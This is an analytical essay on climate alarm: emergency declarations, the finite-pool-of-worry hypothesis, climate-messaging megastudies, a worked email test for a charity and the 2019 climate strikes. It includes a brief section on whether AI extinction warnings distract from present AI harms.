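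Climate emergency declarations have so far given governments little power to abuse. A typical council resolution asks for an action plan within three to six months, and IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, points out that British councils have no clear legal duty to tackle climate change. There is little reason for now to fear rule by emergency powers, but most declarations are also nothing like a wartime mobilisation.

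Another objection is that an emergency lasting decades stops sounding like one. Leon Gibbs, a Reform councillor in North Northamptonshire, made this argument in September 2026 when he called for the council's emergency declaration to be scrapped. He said it made no sense to declare an emergency "while simultaneously working towards a target 24 years away". A Green councillor replied that the target was 24 years away because Reform had moved it from 2030 to 2050.

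A declaration can also expose a government that does little or the opposite. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. Campaigners can use such a contradiction to pressure a government, but voters may conclude that the word means nothing.

### Whether declarations changed policy

British councils that declared climate emergencies tended to have more ambitious or detailed plans for cutting emissions, according to a study by Harvey-Scholes described in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*. This is a correlation, and councillors who already wanted an ambitious plan were probably keener to declare an emergency.

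Emissions data have a similar problem. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that emissions per person fell by 9.3 percent between 2017 and 2019 in British areas aiming for net zero by 2030, and by 5.9 percent in areas aiming for 2050. But Bristol, the first British council to declare an emergency, did so only in November 2018. The declarations and their accompanying targets therefore came too late to have caused most of the fall. Carbon Copy's co-founder acknowledges that the figures don't prove cause and effect.

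Local governments that declared a climate emergency have followed through unevenly. The Environmental Law Foundation, a charity, reviewed 376 British councils and found that about 79 percent had declared an emergency. Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports that many aimed for net zero by 2030 but gave the goal too little weight in their decisions. It also mentions a lack of money and guidance from central government. In Hoboken, New Jersey, Smart Cities Dive reports that the declaration pushed the city to write a climate plan and an inventory of its emissions, which it finished two years later. Both are steps towards cutting emissions but don't reduce them on their own.

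In Victoria, Australia, 39 of the 79 councils had declared a climate emergency by the end of 2022, and 38 of those belonged to regional climate alliances, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*. Even if these councils did more about climate change than others, it would be hard to tell whether the declaration or the alliance was responsible.

The recent withdrawals suggest that some declarations did carry commitments. When Newcastle-under-Lyme rescinded its 2019 declaration in July 2026, it also cancelled its pledge to reach net zero by 2030, and it expects to save £6.2 million by dropping its net zero plans (Lepone, 2026, *Council calls off climate emergency declaration*). But North Northamptonshire abandoned its 2030 target a year before anyone moved to scrap its declaration, so the declaration did not keep the target in place. Residents who want their council to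 insulate homes should ask for a declaration with a budget and a completion date, which they can check the council has kept to.

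## Whether one alarm crowds out another

Britain went into lockdown because of COVID-19 less than a year after the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and some people feared that the pandemic would make the public forget about climate change. Behind this fear is a hypothesis psychologists call the finite pool of worry, which says that worry about one problem reduces worry about others. If the hypothesis is right, every successful warning about one danger makes people care less about some other danger.

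### Fourteen farmers

The idea goes back to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in 1991 that people have a limited but renewable capacity for dealing with emotional events. Their evidence was that people generally prefer to spread them out over time. This preference doesn't show that one worry displaces another, since someone may hope that a car repair and a dental bill don't arrive on the same day and still worry about both.

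The first test involving the climate took place in Argentina. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004), by Hansen, Marx and Weber, describes how 14 farmers planned the crops for an imaginary farm and rated their worry about four risks from 0 to 10. They then received a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that would bring a very dry spring, and repeated the exercise. Nothing else in the scenario changed. The table shows their average ratings, with the totals added.

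| Source of worry | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Worry about politics fell by half a point while worry about the climate rose, which Hansen and colleagues took as evidence of a finite pool of worry. But the fall was not significant at the 5 percent level, and worry about input prices rose by 1.8 points. If the farmers had a fixed amount of worry, the total would have stayed at 28.9. They also all did the exercise in the same order, so politics may have bothered them less the second time because they had already thought about it.

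Hansen and colleagues also found that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 in the two rounds. Neither correlation was statistically significant, because with only 14 people a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction.

The hypothesis became influential despite this thin evidence. Weber (2006) cited the farmers when she warned that making global warming more vivid could reduce concern about other risks. Her summary of the experiment left out how many farmers took part and that worry about input prices rose. She added that Americans seemed to care less about the environment and civil liberties after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but gave no figures.

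### Worry, attention and priority

People who say that one issue has crowded out another may mean that the second issue now gets less worry, less attention or lower priority. Worry is how much a problem troubles someone, attention is how much time they spend reading, talking or thinking about it, and priority is where they rank it when they have to choose.

Suppose climate change is a woman's greatest worry, and she rates that worry at 7 out of 10. Then a pandemic begins, and she rates her worry about it at 9. She now talks about the virus every evening and hardly mentions the climate. Climate change gets less of her attention and ranks second among her worries, but she may still tell a pollster that her worry about it is a 7.

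Attention and priority are limited in a way that worry may not be. People have only so much time, and they can rank only one problem first. Whenever a new crisis begins, fewer people will therefore name an older problem as the country's most important in a poll, even if they worry about it as much as before.

### What happened during the pandemic

COVID-19 allowed a much better test than the farming exercise because it was sudden and affected almost everyone. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about how serious it is for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a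 five-point scale (d = 0.09). Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real.

When Evensen and colleagues asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. Almost equal shares chose each as the bigger threat to the future of the UK.

Yet people were talking about the climate much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of UK tweets in the year before the pandemic took hold there and in 0.064 percent over the following months.

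The study had no comparison group because the pandemic affected everyone in Britain. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys and could have raised concern enough to hide a fall. Evensen and colleagues found no sign that people who had heard about these events had changed their views more than others. But the surveys asked how serious people thought climate change was, which may miss a fall in worry, since people can stop worrying about a problem they still consider serious.

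For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about their worry. Their co-author Weber had popularised the hypothesis. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

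Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. As with climate change, attention to terrorism fell while worry about it rose. The terrorism result is useful because people might link a pandemic with climate change, as two global dangers that scientists had warned about, but terrorism has little to do with either. Some respondents may just have become more anxious about everything, but that too would contradict the idea of a finite pool of worry.

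Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook. Until late March 2020, a median of 0.25 percent of each day's links mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months, that figure fell by 80 percent, to 0.05 percent. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, most strongly in the American West, where record wildfires were burning.

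Spisak and colleagues think such data may be more trustworthy than surveys, in which people can claim concern they don't act on. But people share fewer links about the climate when newspapers publish fewer articles about it, even if their concern hasn't changed. The quick recovery during the wildfires also suggests that many people still cared.

Some evidence supports the original hypothesis. Smirnov and Hsieh found that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). But the angriest users may have moved on to arguing about the pandemic, which would make the remaining tweets calmer even if no individual's feelings changed. Panel surveys avoid this problem by following the same people. In a panel of 7,998 Norwegians, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues found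 a small fall in concern about climate change (*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, 2022). Another team found that concern rose in several European countries. If the pandemic displaced worry about the climate, the effect was small and did not appear everywhere.

### Recessions and wars

Unemployment seems to reduce concern about the climate more than the pandemic did. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (Climate Policy, 2020) summarizes an analysis of more than 155,000 survey responses from 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern tended to fall in hard times, and a rise in unemployment could reduce it sharply in the short term.

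The researchers explain this by the finite pool of worry, but motivated doubt could also explain it. Someone who fears for her job has a reason to oppose climate policies that might cost her money, and opposing them is easier if she doubts the problem. Evensen and colleagues note that after the 2008 recession, people expressed their reduced concern as doubt about whether climate change was real or severe. That fits motivated doubt better than a finite pool of worry, because a person with no worry to spare has no need to change her mind about the science.

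Britain's economy also shrank in 2020, but the government paid most of the wages of millions of workers who were sent home, which limited job losses. This may be why concern about the climate held up. Evensen and colleagues suggest instead that climate change had become a permanent concern for many people since 2008. A deep recession with high unemployment would help show which explanation is right.

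The evidence on war is mixed. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023, in the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried about harmful weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those it had affected least. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex and region.

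This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry, but without a survey from before the war, we can't tell whether the war changed anyone's mind. Some people give extreme answers to every question, which would produce the same pattern. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam had also flooded a large area that June, so respondents may not have separated the war's environmental damage from climate change.

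Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe experiments on people further from the fighting. In one, Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after a message about the climate alone. In another, the war did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Support for policies reflects people's priorities more than their worry, since a voter who has just read about Russian tanks may want to spend the money on defence and still be just as worried about the climate.

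### Whether AI extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics of warnings about AI extinction risk similarly argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee likewise said that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it didn't rule out catastrophe.

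Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely and how significant the outcomes would be, and in the third they rated all three.

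The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

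One result did suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 points, so a slight distraction effect on this measure remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

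The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these experiments and says it is "simply" untrue that extinction risk distracts from immediate harms. That goes too far. Participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, so the ratings measure something close to worry, which the pandemic studies suggest is the least likely of the three to show displacement. The critics are mostly concerned about how legislators, funders and editors use limited time, money and space. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

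Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the argument about institutions. They reconstruct it as a claim that extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
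- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The argument then concludes that these effects distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. They think ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better than talk of extinction does. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased data, for example, might do little to reduce extinction risk. They are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI extinction risk, but readers can check their examples.

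The examples show that present harms still receive attention, but not how much they would have received without the alarm about extinction. Suppose a legislative committee held six hearings on AI last year, all on present harms, and holds ten this year, eight on present harms and two on extinction. These counts alone can't show whether concern about extinction reduced attention to present harms. If the committee would have held ten hearings on present harms anyway, extinction took two of them, but if alarm about extinction persuaded it to hold the four extra hearings, present harms gained two.

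The pandemic findings make displacement more plausible in institutions than in readers' minds, because the time a committee gives an issue is a form of attention. But an institution can also add hearings or raise its budget, and a rule that requires companies to test their systems may help with both extinction risk and present harms. Nobody has shown that extinction talk reduced the time or money devoted to present harms, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't rule this out.

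### When another crisis fills the news

A new crisis is likely to shrink the audience for a warning more than it shrinks concern. A climate post that usually gets 1,000 shares would get only 200 after a fall like the one on Facebook in spring 2020. That wouldn't mean the message had stopped working or readers had stopped caring, and a more frightening version would not necessarily reach more of them. It seems better to postpone a launch that can wait and write directly to existing supporters in the meantime. The brief recovery during the 2020 wildfires suggests it is also useful to have material ready for the next event that brings the subject back into the news.

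Rising unemployment calls for more caution, because concern itself may fall. A message that explains who will pay for a policy, or what jobs it would create, at least addresses one reason people may turn away. The public already ranks AI low among its concerns, so a warning about AI is probably more likely to lose attention to other crises than to take it from them.

An organisation that wants to know whether its warning displaces concern about another issue has to measure concern about both. It could show the warning to a random half of a sample and ask everyone to rate their worry about each problem separately. To measure priority, it could give each person $100 to donate or keep. Suppose that people who saw no message give $20 to a group that fights deepfakes and $10 to one that works on extinction risk. If those who saw an extinction message give $20 and $18, the extra $8 came from money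 they would otherwise have kept. If they give $12 and $18, it came from the deepfake group. People need to be able to keep some of the money, because if they had to donate all $100, any gain for one cause would be a loss for the other.

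## Testing messages against one another

An organisation choosing between a frightening message and a hopeful one needs to know which works better. Most experiments on climate messages can't show this, because each compares one kind of message with a neutral text or no message.

### Why separate studies are hard to compare

Suppose one team finds that a frightening video raised students' concern by d = 0.3, and another finds that a hopeful article raised pensioners' support for a carbon tax by d = 0.2. The video isn't necessarily the better message, because concern is easier to change than policy support and students may be easier to persuade than pensioners. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* lists other differences that can produce such a gap, including how researchers recruited people, how they analysed the answers and what time of year they ran the study.

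Selective publication makes the comparison harder still. Suppose 40 teams test the same message with 50 people per group, and its true effect is d = 0.1. With groups that small, a result has to reach about d = 0.4 to be statistically significant, and about three teams will get there by chance. If journals publish only those three, readers will see an average effect of nearly 0.5, about five times the true one. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) combined ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 before correcting for this bias, so the true average is probably lower.

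### How a megastudy works

A megastudy avoids much of this by testing many messages at the same time, on the same kind of people, and measuring the same outcomes. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes one that aimed to get more Walmart pharmacy customers vaccinated against flu in 2020.

The organisers first decided to measure whether customers got the shot within about three months. They then invited roughly 100 behavioural scientists to propose text messages, received more than 30 designs and chose nine, which together contained 22 versions. They randomly assigned nearly 700,000 customers to receive one of the 22 versions or no message. All 22 did better than no message, and the most effective one described the vaccine as "waiting for you". A megastudy also makes it easy to publish weak results alongside the strongest, whereas a team that tested only one message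 might never write up a disappointing result.

Testing many messages creates two statistical problems. First, if 20 messages all do nothing, one will on average pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. The flu researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by P value and gives each its own threshold. With ten messages, the threshold is 0.005 for the smallest P value, 0.010 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The researcher finds the largest P value that meets its threshold, and counts that message and every message with a smaller P value as a success.

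The other problem is the winner's curse. The top-scoring message is usually both good and lucky, so its measured effect is too large. Suppose ten messages all have a true effect of 0.1. With 100 people per group, the apparent winner will score about 0.25 on average. With 5,000 per group, it will score about 0.12. Duckworth and Milkman advise shrinking the winner's estimate to allow for this.

Some researchers reserve the word "megastudy" for field experiments with an objective outcome. The climate megastudies fit that definition only loosely, because they are online surveys in which people have agreed to read something and mostly report what they think or would do. They are a good guide to which message persuades people who read it, but a poorer guide to what a campaign would achieve.

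### Eleven messages in 63 countries

For the 63-country project, Vlasceanu and colleagues asked researchers around the world for messages that took no more than about five minutes. They received 36 proposals and tested 11 of them on 59,440 people between July 2022 and July 2023. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. With nearly 5,000 people per group, the study could reliably detect effects as small as about d = 0.06. The researchers excluded another 24,000 people who failed attention checks or a practice task. Some of those checks came after the message, so a tiring message could have changed who remained in its group.

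The table shows the best message for each of the four outcomes. The ranges are 94 percent credible regions, which have a 94 percent chance of containing the true effect if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Ratings of four statements, 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel close | 2.3% (1.6 to 2.9) |
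| Support for climate policy | Ratings of nine policies, 0 to 100 | A letter to a future generation | 2.6% (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Willingness to share information | Yes or no to posting a fact on social media | The doom message | 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Tree planting | Pages of a tedious task completed, 0 to 8 | None | No increase |

The doom message opened by claiming that climate change is happening much faster, and will have a much greater impact, than scientists had thought. After the line about polar bears and "what terrors are possible", it used pictures and text to warn of threats "much closer at hand and much more catastrophic" than rising seas. For the letter, participants thought of a small child they knew, imagined that child as an adult in 2055, and wrote to the child's family about what they themselves had done to protect the planet.

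The fear message in the table did best only on sharing, but the message that strengthened belief the most was frightening too. It described recent disasters in the participant's own region, which for Americans included two hurricanes that killed 232 people, then asked participants to write about how climate change would affect them, their families and their communities. In the terms of fear-appeal research, it raised susceptibility as well as severity. Its success fits the health research, where threats worked better when they affected the reader personally.

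The gloomy text made people more willing to share a practical tip, that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut the emissions from their food by 60 percent. This doesn't show that gloomy posts themselves spread further. The analysis also left out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

### Why the doom message reduced tree planting

The tree task was the only outcome that required much effort. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for every completed page, 333,333 in total.

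Four messages reduced tree planting, and two of them were not gloomy: the letter to a future generation and a flier inviting people to work together with their fellow citizens. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that messages stressing the consequences of climate change may make planting a few trees seem futile. If that explained the result, it would be some of the best evidence for the critics of alarm, but it does not easily account for the two messages that were not gloomy.

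A simpler explanation is that people ran out of time. The messages that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest to get through, and the tree task came after the other three outcomes had been measured. The doom group also rated eight emotions twice, while the control group could leave its page of Dickens after ten seconds. Someone who has used up the 15 minutes she set aside for a survey will plant fewer trees, whatever she has read.

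When the researchers adjusted for the time people spent on each message, five of the 11 increased tree planting. The doom message was not one of them, so its content may still have discouraged planting. The adjustment can't fully separate a message's length from its content, because the time people spent depended largely on what they had to read or write.

The task left little room for improvement, because 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages, the maximum. In the whole sample 51 percent did, so the average loss across all the messages was small. The tree result is at least as much a reason to avoid long messages as frightening ones.

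### Sceptics, the undecided and single countries

The evidence of harm is stronger for policy support. No message lowered support on average, but the doom message lowered it among people whose belief in climate change ranged from very low to about 65 on the 100-point scale. Vlasceanu and colleagues count people below 35 as sceptics, so the harm extended to the undecided, whom a campaign may most want to win over. Yet the same message made even sceptics more willing to share the tip about meat.

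This finding is also uncertain because the researchers asked about belief only after people had seen a message, and had to estimate what each person would have answered without it. Average belief was 86 out of 100, so relatively few participants were sceptics. The statistical model also assumed that a message's effect changes steadily as belief rises, so the estimate for sceptics rests partly on how believers responded. An experiment that recruited several thousand sceptics could give a firmer answer.

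Results for single countries are much less reliable. Vlasceanu and colleagues built an online tool that shows how each message did in each country, but they warn users to consider the sample sizes. In one example, telling people that 99 percent of climate scientists agree raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. Romania had 411 participants, or about 34 per group, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or larger. Testing eleven messages on four outcomes in 63 countries also involves 2,772 comparisons, and nearly 140 of them would be expected to be significant at the 5 percent level by chance, even if no message had any effect. Only the United States, with 7,912 participants, had a large enough sample to detect effects as small as d = 0.16.

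In a commentary for Resilience, members of the team wrote that their results suggest "very serious downsides to doomerism". That is a reasonable interpretation of the policy result among people who aren't already convinced, but a weak one of the tree result, and it leaves out the large increase in sharing.

### The ten most-cited messages

Voelkel and colleagues chose the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies, rather than asking for proposals, and tested them on 13,544 Americans. *Nature Climate Change* accepted the plan in advance, in August 2023. Publication therefore didn't depend on a striking result, which removes the main cause of selective publication.

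Six of the ten messages significantly changed more than one attitude, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. Messages about the scientific consensus had the strongest effect on the belief that the world has warmed over the past century, according to the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment. These overall figures are a good guide to how large an effect to expect from a threatening or hopeful message, but they don't show which kind works better because they don't separate the two. If a communicator claims that a new slogan raised support by 15 points, the most likely explanations are that the sample was small or that the slogan was picked from several because it scored well by chance.

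The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, while in the 63-country study the effects depended on what people already believed. Both findings could be true, because party is only a rough guide to belief. Many Republicans accept that the climate is warming, so a message could put off committed sceptics without making much difference to the average Republican.

None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes, but several of the exercises Goldwert and colleagues tested did. Those exercises may have been stronger than a short text, because they often asked people to write or reflect, and the most successful one argued that donating works. If the ten message groups and the control group were the same size, Voelkel and colleagues had about 1,230 people in each and could have missed an effect smaller than about d = 0.11.

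Voelkel and colleagues also tried to find out why the successful messages worked. The most effective ones changed several beliefs at once, however, and the experiment couldn't show which change mattered. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, advised environmental advocates to "be realistic about the modest effects" of a single short message. The team plans to test the most effective messages in field experiments.

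### Whether emotion beats information

Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch of the University of Geneva took the older approach of pooling separate studies. Their meta-analysis compares 15 strategies across 71 publications, 481 effect sizes and 216,033 participants, according to Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026). The average effect was positive but small. Strategies that aimed to stir emotion did better than those that mainly presented scientific evidence, and messages with images did better than text alone.

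In Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*, the researchers single out two emotional strategies, storytelling and awe, and describe awe as a sense of wonder at the beauty of nature. Awe of that kind is pleasant, and a photograph of a glacier at dawn may produce it without suggesting danger. A story can be frightening or cheerful. The finding that emotion works better than information is therefore no evidence that dread works better than hope.

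Appeals to responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you", had little or no consistent effect, and the researchers warn that they may provoke reactance. This was also true of appeals to collective responsibility. The result is compatible with the evidence in favour of collective efficacy, because telling people that they are responsible for a job doesn't tell them that they can do it. A reader who hears only that her town must cut its emissions, for example, has no new reason to think that the town will succeed.

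The meta-analysis compares strategies across studies that also differed in audience and outcome, a common weakness of meta-analyses. Studies that followed open-science standards, such as registering their plans in advance, reported somewhat smaller effects, as we would expect if selective publication had inflated the others. The true average effect is therefore probably a little smaller than the meta-analysis's already small estimate.

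### One message and years of coverage

Most of the pooled experiments measured people's responses after a single exposure. According to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*, Brosch finds this encouraging because he thinks repetition would strengthen the effects. The article also describes the impact of emotional messages as lasting, but single-exposure experiments are poor evidence of that.

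Repetition did help in the Walmart study, where several texts worked better than one. But those texts were about getting a flu shot, which takes ten minutes, and a reminder is all that someone who forgot needs. A tenth article about collapsing ice sheets doesn't remind readers of a task. It could deepen their concern or lead them to stop reading such articles. The small 1977 experiment with repeated warnings gave tentative evidence that very frightening messages lose their effect sooner.

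A survey experiment also can't measure the effect of past coverage, because the control group has lived through it too. Suppose ten years of alarming headlines raised a country's average concern from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and more headlines wouldn't raise it further. An experimenter who shows one more alarming article to half a sample will find an average of 60 in both groups and report no effect. That would be correct for the one article, but anyone who applied it to the ten years of coverage would miss a 20-point rise. The experiment would also find no effect if the headlines had instead lowered concern from 60 to 40 and one more article didn't lower it further.

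Years of coverage also lead editors to give the subject more space, politicians to respond, opponents to organise, and friends to discuss what they have read. A participant alone at a keyboard experiences none of this. The megastudies can help a writer choose between two versions of a message, but they can't prove either side of the dispute over alarm right about what decades of alarming news did to the public.

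### Testing a message before sending it

Professional judgement does not predict the effects of messages reliably enough to replace testing. In an experiment linked to the 63-country study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how the messages would affect Americans. The academics were better at predicting the effects on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

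A hypothetical river charity has 24,000 email subscribers and two drafts of an appeal for money to restore a flood plain. One opens with a flooded street and the other with volunteers planting willows. The drafts are the same length and end with the same request, word for word, so any difference in results comes from the opening.

The charity should choose its main outcome before it sends anything. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever of opens, clicks and gifts favours the draft it already prefers. The best choice is whether a subscriber gives money within a month. Unlike a click, a gift costs the subscriber money, and the charity's records show whether each subscriber gave, including those who never opened the email.

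About 2 percent of subscribers give in a month without an appeal, and the charity decides that an email is worth sending if it raises this to 3 percent. Lehr's rule for yes-or-no outcomes puts the sample needed to detect that increase at 16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01², or 3,900 people per group. The charity randomly assigns 8,000 subscribers to each draft and 8,000 to receive no email. These groups are more than large enough to compare each draft with no email, but they can reliably detect a difference between the drafts only if it is at least about 0.8 percentage points.

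After a month, 2.0 percent of people who got no email have given, compared with 3.1 percent of those who got the email about the willows and 3.6 percent of those who got the one about the drowned street. Both emails clearly increased giving. The frightening street email brought in 40 more gifts than the willows email, but the difference of half a percentage point, give or take 0.6, could be chance.

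The charity checks its list again after three months, as planned. By then, 6 percent of those who got the frightening email have unsubscribed, compared with 4 percent of those who got the hopeful one. This difference of 160 people is too large to be chance. If the average gift is $25 and the average subscriber gives $10 a year, the frightening email has raised at most about $1,000 more than the hopeful one but loses about $1,600 more a year. The charity should therefore send the hopeful email. With other figures the frightening email would be the better choice, so the charity needed the second measurement to decide.

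A campaign with no mailing list can pay for an online survey and give participants real money to keep or donate, but the delayed measurement is very expensive. Detecting an immediate effect of d = 0.10 takes 1,600 people per message. If the effect halves within two weeks, detecting it then takes 6,400. If only a quarter of participants return, as in the study by Goldwert and colleagues, the campaign has to start with 25,600 per message, which few can afford. A small campaign would do better to rely on the published megastudies when choosing between drafts, and use its own test to catch large mistakes, such as a sentence that most readers misunderstand.

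## Judging whether alarm produced the 2019 climate protests

Experiments can't measure what years of alarming news do to the public, so defenders of alarm can point to history instead. Their best example is 2019, when millions of people marched for the climate and Greta Thunberg, the movement's most famous speaker, had told world leaders to panic. If alarm brought the crowds out, its effect was far larger than any that a survey experiment has shown.

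### From one striker to several million

On 20 August 2018, Greta Thunberg, then 15, skipped school to sit outside the Swedish parliament. She came back every school day for three weeks and posted about it on Instagram and Twitter, according to the University of Tartu's *Who follows in the steps of Greta Thunberg*. Students elsewhere soon copied her. In October, students around Castlemaine, a small Australian town, organised eight strikes of 20 to 50 people each, according to the Australian chapter of *Protest for a future II* by de Moor, Uba and colleagues (2020).

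The IPCC published its report on 1.5 degrees of warming on 8 October 2018, and Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses civil disobedience, launched at the end of that month. On 2 November, people in 19 places across Sweden joined Thunberg's strike, though the crowds were still small. In January 2019, five months after the school strikes began, she told delegates at Davos to panic.

Students then held global strikes under the name Fridays for Future in March, May, September and November 2019. The table shows turnout at the March and September strikes. The city figures are researchers' estimates, and the German totals come from Clean Energy Wire's *“Fridays for Future” strikes have expanded far beyond just students*.

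| Place | 15 March 2019 | 20–27 September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Over 1 million or over 1.6 million, depending on the source | 7.6 million |
| Germany | 300,000 | 1.4 million |
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |

The worldwide totals rest largely on organisers' reports, which can be far too high. The German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft attributes the Berlin figure of 270,000 to "organizers and others", but the lowest estimate was 100,000. If organisers everywhere had exaggerated that much, about 2.8 million people would have marched in September instead of 7.6 million. Even that would have been a very large number for a campaign that one teenager had started 13 months earlier.

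### What the claim says

The claim that alarm produced the protests means that far fewer people would have marched if Thunberg, Extinction Rebellion and climate scientists had described the problem in calmer terms and everything else had stayed the same.

A communicator controls only the message, so she needs to know whether the message led people to march. Showing that the marchers were alarmed does not establish this, because they might have been just as alarmed for years, or a drought or wildfire might have frightened them rather than a speech.

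Alarm could also have caused the protests by affecting very few people. Thunberg has said that learning about climate change as a child contributed to a depression. Suppose fear drove her to strike, and millions of others joined because their friends were going. Then the protests would not have happened without alarm, even though an alarming leaflet would have persuaded hardly any of the marchers to join.

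### The evidence that alarm mattered

The movements used alarming language. Extinction Rebellion's first demand was "Tell the truth", meaning that governments should declare a climate emergency. Thunberg asked people to act "as if our house is on fire". But after telling her audience at Davos to panic, she added "And then I want you to act", as the Women's Media Center quotes her, and she also said in speeches that there was still time to change everything. She combined a severe threat with a reason to act, the mixture that has worked best in experiments on fear appeals. Even if her speeches did bring people out to protest, we would learn little from that about messages that offer only doom.

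The timing is weaker evidence. The protests grew in the months after the IPCC report, but Thunberg's strike began seven weeks before it. Campaigners had also held worldwide marches called Rise for Climate that September.

Turnout also jumped when the news had not become much more alarming. According to *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, 2019), Stockholm's weekly strikes had drawn a couple of hundred people at most, and one of the main organisers hoped for a little over 1,000 on 15 March. Between 3,000 and 5,000 came. Climate change can't have become that much more frightening in a week, but students around the world had agreed to strike on that date.

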